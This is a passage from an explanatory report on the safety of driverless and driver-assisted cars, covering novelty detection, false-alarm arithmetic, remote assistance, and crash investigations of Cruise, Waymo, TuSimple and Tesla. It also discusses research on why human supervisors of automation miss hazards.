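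*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

This method measures distance in units of normal variation. If cars vary a lot in length and little in height, an extra meter of height counts for much more than an extra meter of length. The method can miss an unusual object if the network discarded whatever made it unusual before producing the features.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested all three methods on road photographs containing objects missing from the training data. The researchers set each threshold so that the method flagged 95 percent of the pixels belonging to those objects, then measured how many ordinary pixels it flagged by mistake.

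| Method | False alarms, objects anywhere in the scene | False alarms, obstacles on the road ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 72% | 17% |
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 77% |
| Distance from training data | 87% | 13% |
| Training on examples of unrelated objects | 15% | 0.8% |

The first three methods were nearly useless on whole scenes. The last one trained the network to be uncertain about objects from an unrelated collection of photographs, which also made it uncertain about other strange objects. Later methods have reduced the false alarm rate on this benchmark to a few percent or less. This is progress, but a benchmark of photographs doesn't test how a car would respond when an object is flagged.

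Unfamiliar objects are also only part of the problem. Some are harmless, such as a van with a new paint scheme, and Waymo's cars have made serious mistakes with familiar objects such as utility poles and school buses. Even a perfect novelty detector would have had little reason to flag the pole in the Phoenix alley.

### Independent monitors

A rule-based monitor checks the system's output instead of its familiarity with the scene. One rule might reject any path that leaves too little room to stop. Another might require the system to assume that a pedestrian who was three meters away half a second ago is still nearby, even if the cameras have lost sight of her. A third might compare the wheels' motion with the software's commands.

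Such rules are easy to inspect and do not depend on training data. But somebody has to think of each rule, and a monitor that relies on the main perception software shares that software's errors.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. The table uses a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and assumes that the software meets something it can't handle in one mile out of 10,000, or 400 miles a week. The detection rates are invented.

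| Setting | Dangers caught | False alarms per ordinary mile | Dangers missed per week | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 4 | 400,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 20 | 40,000 |
| Reluctant | 70% | 0.1% | 120 | 4,000 |

At the middle setting, only about one alarm in 106 is real. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does next. If each alarm sends a question to remote staff, they would get 40,000 a week, or about four a minute, which a few dozen people could easily answer. If each alarm makes the car brake hard, the fleet would make 40,000 needless emergency stops a week, and other drivers would hit some of the cars from behind.

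The same reasoning gives a rule for when to act. If *p* is the probability of danger, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the car should respond when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Slowing by a few miles per hour might do a thousandth as much harm as missing a danger, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is 0.1 percent. If hard braking does a tenth as much harm, it is worthwhile only above 9 percent. A car with several grades of response can therefore start with a mild one while it collects more evidence, but Uber's software had almost no intermediate responses.

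The simulated last-resort brake described earlier would have the same problem. If one crossing in 10,000 were dangerous, about 145 of every 146 activations would be unnecessary.

### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that SAE's standard describes this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Smith had been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to the concept when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's intersections during the power cut. The term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", a change Smith considers unfortunate.

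Stopping on a railway crossing or just past a blind bend on a freeway can be more dangerous than driving on. Pulling over avoids some of these places, but the car must find a clear space and steer into it using the same perception and planning that may be failing. The Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix was pulling over at the time.

Cruise dealt with this by sorting malfunctions into five grades. A car with the mildest grade could finish its shift. A car with the second completed its trip under tighter limits, then went back for repair. The third grade made the car pull over, and the fourth made it slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. With the most severe, it stopped quickly in its lane. This scale is sensible for broken parts, but a car in perfect working order can still misinterpret what has just happened.

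### The pedestrian beneath the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove forward with her beneath it. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the Cruise car's data and video, in a technical report that Cruise (2024) released with parts blacked out.

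| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk beyond the intersection, against the signal, as both cars accelerate toward it |
| −4.7 | Having crossed the Cruise car's lane, she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is traveling at 18.4 miles per hour |
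| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 miles per hour |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour |

An attentive human probably could not have avoided the first impact. According to Exponent, drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard, and the woman was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. A computer could have reacted faster, and Exponent calculates that a braking command at the moment she landed would have stopped the car about 21 feet later, just short of her. Exponent also suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted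 to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment at which braking could have prevented the collision.

Koopman also criticizes what the car did earlier. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the car's own path.

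Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have made the second movement without investigating first.

The car drove on because its collision software got the location of the impact wrong. The software based that location on where the object had been just before contact. The lidar sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out toward the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered only a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car set off to find a place to stop.

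Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle or something similarly large as a possible person. It had therefore already classed the collision as one with a vulnerable road user when the car moved off, so better classification would not have helped at this point. The car moved off because the software wrongly located the impact on the side of the car, and because engineers had decided in advance that a car could drive away from a side impact with a pedestrian.

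The evidence that something was wrong kept growing. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Two seconds after the car set off, one of its front wheels began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. A simple comparison of wheel speeds, unrelated to recognizing people, finally stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

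Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for the staff. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly.

Waiting after a collision would hold up very little traffic. At the rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's fleet would have about five police-reportable crashes a week. Even if minor contacts were ten times as common, a one-minute wait after each would block roads for less than an hour a week across the whole fleet. Danger is also much more likely just after a collision than on an ordinary mile, so these stops would be needless far less often.

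After Waymo's car hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it waited in its lane while a remote agent called 911, and moved to the curb later when the agent gave it directions, according to the NTSB. But Waymo has told Senator Markey that its system will pull over after a collision whether or not staff confirm this. Waymo did not explain in its letter how the car first checks that nobody is underneath.

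California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not explained the dragging to regulators. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November, covering 950 vehicles according to Koopman.

### An old command at highway speed

A system can also fail to check its own condition even when no learned software is at fault. On April 6, 2022, a truck belonging to the self-driving company TuSimple veered left on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) attributes the crash to a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, citing the company's report to NHTSA and a Wall Street Journal account of an internal document. The truck carried out the command after the two people in the cab tried to switch on the automated system before its computer had initialized.

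At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road. The safety driver took the wheel quickly enough to limit the damage to a scuffed tire and a radar unit. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties.

TuSimple called the crash human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University considered that misleading, because any one of three ordinary safeguards would have prevented the crash. The system should not have been able to switch on while it was not working, should have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and should never have allowed so sharp a turn at that speed. The researchers are right that mistakenly pressing a button should not be enough to steer a truck into a wall. TuSimple grounded its fleet and later added automatic checks.

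None of these checks requires the software to interpret the road scene. They are also much easier to get right than detecting strange objects, so their absence is harder to excuse.

### What remote staff can do

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck might request help from remote staff at an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars request help in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed, and the software usually resolves the situation before anyone answers. Waymo's remote staff do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Zoox shows its remote staff what the car's sensors detect and what the software plans to do.

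Waymo reports a typical one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, and treats the variation as a serious risk. Delay matters a great deal when a person drives the car remotely, but when the person only gives advice, their thinking time matters more. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, but 183 feet in the five seconds a person might need to study a scene and reply. Waymo accepts that its staff cannot help avoid an imminent collision.

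The companies also plan for cases where a vehicle gets no answer from staff. Aurora's trucks should pull safely off the freeway if nobody replies, and Waymo's cars should find a place to pull over if they lose the connection. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and takes robotaxis out of service when staff are overstretched. This would have helped Waymo during San Francisco's power cut only if it had been able to withdraw cars faster than requests for help arrived.

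Tesla's staff can also drive its cars remotely at low speed, which the company calls a last resort for rare cases. Electrek (2026) counts three crashes with a remote operator driving, out of 22 incidents that Tesla had reported. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, then drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 a remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both crashes happened in Austin, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The third crash was in Houston. Some extra risk is expected because operators take over in difficult situations, but three of 22 incidents is a large share for something Tesla describes as rare.

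### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident involving a Waymo car in Austin on January 12, 2026. The empty car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather. As a cautious system should, it stopped, before any other vehicle did, and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

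Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Senator Markey's office sees the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent held an American driver's license or received delayed images. The lack of a license seems an unlikely explanation, since the agent worked in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide a bus that had stopped to load children.

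The objection about rejecting advice is stronger. The car can reject an agent's suggested path through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But it requested help with the bus because its evidence was inconclusive, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car estimates an 80 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1 percent of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 4 to 1. A "No" multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, which lowers the probability to about 4 percent. Software that relies on the agents' answers will therefore drive on, even though its first estimate was right. If agents were wrong 5 percent of the time, the probability would still be 17 percent.

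A 4 percent chance of passing children at a bus stop is too high when waiting takes half a minute. The car could have stayed put until the bus moved, or asked a second agent when the first one's "No" contradicted its own estimate. Waymo tests its staff for each type of request, retrains them every six months and suspends them from live work after a mistake. These measures should reduce the error rate, but with enough requests some answers will still be wrong.

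### Backups and safety standards

Driverless cars carry spare computers, sensors and power supplies, so that the failure of one part does not disable the car. This redundancy would not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because every part did what its designers had specified. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault in the usual sense.

Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and it is the subject of ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations. They must also search for unknown ones, through varied testing and monitoring of cars in use, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

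The standard cannot list the unknown hazards, and test driving cannot rule out rare ones. A company that complies has therefore searched for hazards in a disciplined way and judged the remaining risk tolerable, but its cars may still have a serious fault that nobody has encountered yet.

UL 4600 is a safety standard first published in 2020. Koopman supports it, but he also led its drafting. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim and an independent assessment. One claim might be that the car never moves after a collision until it has established where every nearby person is. The evidence could include tests with dummies under the bumper, in positions that the lidar can't cover. Once the cars are in service, the developer must also track signs that a claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

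This would have exposed the weak point in Cruise's design if somebody had written that claim down. UL 4600 helps by listing many hazards for developers to consider, but it sets no maximum crash rate and leaves much to the judgment of the people making the argument. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have been expected to track the woman after the Nissan hit her. A company that sees an event that way is unlikely to test for it.

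## Drivers who must supervise the system

Driver assistance depends on a person to catch errors that the software does not flag. Uber's operator in Tempe had the same job and was looking down before the crash. Her inattention was extreme, but experiments suggest that many careful people are also poor at this job and become less attentive as the system improves.

### A job that gets harder as the machine improves

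*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, drew on industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever they could not automate. The remaining work is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Watching the system and taking over from it are both difficult. Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Making operators of industrial plants keep a log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without practice and an operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived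 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a driver taking over from a car has a few seconds.

As a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017).

Better software can make a car more dangerous for a while. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Its driver expects trouble and catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, missing one every 100,000 miles. An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 72 percent of them, missing one about every 36,000 miles. The car is now almost three times as dangerous, even though its software is 100 times as reliable. If the driver kept catching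 72 percent, the software would have to average 28,000 miles between mistakes for the car to be as safe as before.

The first catch rate is invented, but 72 percent is the share of drivers who avoided an obstacle in a Volvo experiment described below.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent across many tasks.

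Drivers are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalyzes experiments in which people watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each one showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. When the share of clips with a hazard fell from 50 to 4 percent, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often.

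The main cause is a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Suppose the evidence for a hazard varies around 0 in ordinary scenes and around a higher value *d′* in dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If a share *p* of scenes are dangerous, a viewer makes the fewest errors by reporting a hazard whenever the evidence exceeds

*d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

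The second term grows as hazards become rarer. The table shows the effect for *d′* = 2.5.

| Share of scenes with a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 72% | 0.1% |

This viewer can distinguish the two kinds of scene equally well in every row. The misses increase because the viewer treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which would be a terrible policy for a driver. Real people also raise their threshold, but not as far as in the last row.

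These experiments used brief clips, and a hazard in 4 percent of clips is far more common than the mistakes of a good driving system, so the effect may be larger or smaller on a real road. In the laboratory, though, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies and only one increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether they had answered correctly. The bursts also caused more false alarms. The equivalent in a car would be to stage frequent failures, but Bainbridge had already warned against that because the operator would stop trusting the system.

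### Thirty minutes behind another car

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Volvo researchers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers would take over from a car that had driven almost perfectly. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees sat behind the wheel while the car steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometers (43 miles) per hour. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it.

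The first 30 drivers were told to supervise but got no reminders to look at the road, and the car braked for the object by itself. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake or give a warning. Whenever these drivers looked away from the road too much, the researchers reminded them to watch it. Sixteen of the drivers got written instructions, and the other 60 took a half-hour class, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of those who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

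| Preparation | Hands on wheel required | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | No | 16 | 5 |
| Class | No | 30 | 7 |
| Class | Yes | 30 | 9 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object. The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance.

Inattention in the final moments does not explain the crashes. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) found from the videos that all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Seven of the nine who crashed in the hands-on group were holding the wheel. Even so, about half of all the drivers who crashed never started to steer, and none braked.

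The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected the car to do. After the test, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. Drivers with low trust typically began steering 1.9 seconds before they reached the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust. One driver was about to steer around the garbage bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Victor and colleagues compare this to two players who each leave a ball for the other to catch.

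A driver without automation knows that nobody else will brake, but a supervising driver has to notice the hazard and also predict that the car won't respond to it. Half an hour of excellent driving by the car is evidence against that prediction, and for many drivers it outweighed what they had learned in class.

The 28 percent figure does not apply directly to traffic. With 76 drivers, the true rate could be from about 19 to 39 percent. The drivers knew they were in a test, and some thought hitting a soft object would be harmless. They rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their ratings. Nobody drove the same test by hand, so the experiment can't show how many crashes the automation caused.

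Other studies had similar results. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* did include manual driving, in a simulator, and found that drivers using the automation responded to hazards later and with less time left before a collision. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people made several trips with a reliable system that then failed without warning. Two of the 22 hit the obstacle, a much lower share than in the Volvo test, but most of the others intervened late.

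The Volvo scenario resembles a known weakness of real systems. Jalopnik's *This Test Shows Why Tesla Autopilot Crashes Keep Happening* describes a test filmed by the BBC in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system, followed another car. The car ahead changed lanes at the last moment, revealing a stationary car, and the Tesla hit the stationary car.

### How far a car travels during a takeover

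Even a driver who responds correctly needs time to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 meters in that time. The average varied widely between studies. Takeovers were faster when the situation was urgent and the request came with a sound or vibration, and slower when the driver was holding a phone or another device.

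Most of this research is about requested takeovers, in which an alarm prompts the driver to take control. When the car fails without warning, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a stopped truck comes into view 200 meters ahead of a car traveling at 70 miles per hour. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 70 meters, so the braking must begin within 4.2 seconds. If the car signals the driver to take over as soon as the truck is visible, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking will have 1.5 seconds to spare.

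Now suppose the car gives no alarm. A system that brakes gently would need to start braking about 1.2 seconds after the truck comes into view, and until then a working car and a failing one behave identically. If the driver waits one more second to be sure the system has failed, then needs 2.7 seconds to take over, a total of 4.9 seconds has passed and the car hits the truck at about 40 miles per hour. An alert driver with a foot near the brake might take over in only 1.5 seconds and would stop just in time.

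The driver could avoid the danger by braking as soon as the truck appears, without waiting to see what the car does. But the car would have handled nearly all such trucks by itself, so a driver who always did this would get little use out of the automation.

### Not knowing which scenes are hard

Supervision is easier when the supervisor knows where to expect mistakes. A driving instructor expects a learner to struggle with a busy roundabout and watches more closely there. A car's software may handle the roundabout well and then fail somewhere that looks easy, where the driver has little reason to be more alert. For example, a Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley.

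DeGuzman (2019) tested whether it helps drivers to know in advance when a system will fail. Sixteen people learned to identify the situations in which a simulated system would fail, then experienced both those failures and others they could not foresee. Before the predictable failures, they changed how they monitored the drive, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner.

Drivers seem to be poor at spotting signs of danger on their own. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips of automated cars doing something abnormal, such as weaving in their lane or braking sharply. They asked more than 400 people to judge such scenes and reported that two-thirds failed to recognize the risk beforehand. That figure is probably too high for ordinary driving, because these people were watching videos and drivers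 may be more likely to upload surprising events than predictable ones.

The driver must also decide whether a strange maneuver is an error. If the car slows on an empty street, it may be braking for a shadow, or it may have detected a child the driver has not seen. Pressing the accelerator is right in the first case but could kill the child in the second. Bainbridge identified the same difficulty in control rooms. If a company installs a computer because its judgment is better than the operator's, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

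Experience can make drivers sure of a car long before its record justifies it. A car that brakes a little later than its driver would, but always stops, gives the driver practice at not intervening, as Hackaday pointed out in 2018. Suppose a commuter's car has stopped correctly behind 500 queues of traffic, two each working day for a year. By the rule of three, it could still fail at one queue in 170, or about once every four months.

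Drivers sometimes do not know whether the system is on. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes groups of people riding in a Tesla, including one driver who thought Autopilot was steering through a twisty stretch of road when it was off. Endsley reported similar confusion in an earlier study and blamed it on the lack of a noticeable sound when the system switched off.

### Tesla's crashes with crossing trucks

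Much of the real-world evidence comes from Tesla because it has sold driver assistance to millions of people. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, the car was traveling at 74 miles per hour and the truck had been in view for about ten seconds. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

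Almost the same crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, and it also killed the driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit a truck crossing the road, and neither he nor the car braked. Ten seconds is too short for monotony to have dulled his attention, though he may already have trusted the system from earlier trips.

In both cases the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for inattention caused by relying too much on the automation. It also criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, which the company had not designed it for. An attentive driver would have seen a truck across the road in daylight and braked. The software failed to detect the truck or respond to it, and its past performance had probably encouraged the driver to stop looking.

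NHTSA found the same pattern on a larger scale in an investigation of Autopilot that ended in April 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The agency linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for an update that added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough, after about 20 further crashes in cars that had received the update. An update that halved the crash rate would still leave many crashes in a fleet of 2 million, so these crashes do not show that it failed. Without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, nobody outside Tesla can calculate its effect.

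### Who was to blame in Key Largo

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving Autopilot. The driver, George McGee, was using the system in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

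The jury put one-third of the responsibility on Tesla and two-thirds on McGee. Tesla owed about 243 million dollars, of which 200 million was punitive damages and the rest was its share of the compensation. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The company said it would appeal.

McGee's mistake was easy to avoid, so it is reasonable that he bore most of the blame. The jury could also reasonably conclude that Tesla should have expected such mistakes, because a driver who believes the car will stop has less reason to avoid reaching for a dropped phone.

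The harder cases involve drivers who are watching the road but still respond too late. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people hold such drivers responsible even when they could not reasonably have avoided the collision. In the Volvo test, that would mean blaming people who had taken the class, kept their eyes on the road and held the wheel as instructed.

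### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving handles much more than Autopilot, including turns and traffic lights in cities, so its drivers have more kinds of mistakes to catch. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars equipped with it, after four collisions in poor visibility. The agency was still investigating in 2026.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations. According to a Xinhua report reprinted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA had 58 reports of the software running red lights, entering the wrong lane or breaking other rules. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light at an intersection and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to look at how the software behaves at railway crossings. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), published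 eleven months later, describes continuing incidents.

A supervisor may have little time to correct a mistake at a red light. If a waiting car sets off too early, accelerating at 2 meters per second squared, it moves about 7 meters in 2.7 seconds, enough to put the whole car past the stop line. A driver who has watched it wait at hundreds of red lights will probably not have a foot ready over the brake.

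The 58 reports do not give a failure rate, because they depend on people noticing and reporting violations, and drivers who corrected the car in time had less reason to complain. Human drivers also run red lights, usually without anyone filing a report.

NHTSA also sends special teams to investigate crashes. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 of these investigations into crashes of Teslas suspected of using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at high speed while using an automated driving feature and killed a 76-year-old woman in the house. The first reports do not establish whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

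In October 2026 NHTSA was also considering whether to investigate a petition's allegations that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. An investigation would affect about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its driver assistance prevents crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles its cars were driven with Autopilot technology and one for every 993,000 miles without it. It put the American average at one every 702,000 miles.

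These figures compare different kinds of driving, so they don't show that Autopilot prevents more than four out of five crashes. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. They also take over in difficult situations, so the riskiest miles can be counted as manual driving. Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or a similar restraint deployed, whereas the national average includes milder collisions. Teslas are also newer than the average car.

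Transportation researcher Noah Goodall tried to correct for some of this in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023). Adjusting for road type removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, and also adjusting for drivers' ages removed the rest. His data were limited and predate the current software, so they do not show that Full Self-Driving has no benefit today. Research by IIHS and its affiliate in 2024 also found little evidence that similar systems from Nissan and BMW prevented crashes.

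Tesla's figures also measure the software and the driver together. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes a dangerous mistake, or that drivers catch most of its mistakes, in which case the cars would crash more often without them. Outsiders could tell which only if Tesla published how often drivers take over to prevent a collision.

### Reminders, lockouts and training

Reminders to watch the road change where drivers look. In the Volvo experiments, the share of glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 percent when drivers got instructions and reminders, and glances of more than eight seconds disappeared. Such long glances are dangerous, so the reminders are useful, even though some drivers who were looking at the object still hit it.

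Carmakers can measure attention with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a sensor that detects pressure on the steering wheel. The wheel sensor is a weaker check because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, much as the operators Bainbridge described filled in a log without reading the numbers. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also described accidentally switching the system off while trying to show that they were holding the wheel.

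Holding the wheel did not measurably change when the Volvo drivers started steering. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that it may help more with other failures, such as a car that suddenly drifts out of its lane, because a driver with both hands on the wheel can resist the movement at once.

People also learn how to satisfy the alerts. A 2024 IIHS study followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by almost two-thirds. The drivers had learned to respond quickly, but many soon went back to what they had been doing.

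Lockouts, which temporarily stop inattentive drivers from using the system, give them a stronger reason to pay attention. One driver in the interview study described being locked out after missing the reminders during a phone call. Lockouts plausibly change behavior, but the record since Tesla's 2023 recall cannot show by how much. Few companies have strong safeguards of this kind. When IIHS rated 14 driver assistance systems in 2024, it judged 11 poor at keeping drivers engaged, including both of Tesla's.

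Tesla's customers have also pressed the company to relax the alerts. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed with a suggestion to stop reminding people to hold the wheel once they had driven 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving. The Volvo results suggest that these drivers need the reminders more than beginners do. They know better how the system behaves, but they have also had the most time to start trusting it completely.

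Training has had mixed results. It helped DeGuzman's participants with failures they had learned to recognize. In the Volvo tests, 27 percent of the drivers who took the class crashed, compared with 31 percent of those given written instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The class covered objects in the road, but the drivers then spent 30 minutes with a car that never needed their help. Training cannot cover failures the maker has not yet discovered, and a software update can make some of it out of date.

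### Level 3 and the promise of a warning

Level 3 systems give drivers a more realistic job, which is to take over on request without having to watch the road beforehand. UN Regulation 157, the international regulation for these systems, generally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but some drivers need more than ten. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A Level 3 car therefore has to be able to stop safely even if nobody responds.

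Drivers can also get less warning when something breaks. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* simulated a system that gave drivers 45 seconds to take over when the car was approaching the end of the automated section, but only 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of its sensors. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1,400 meters in 45 seconds and 250 meters in 8.

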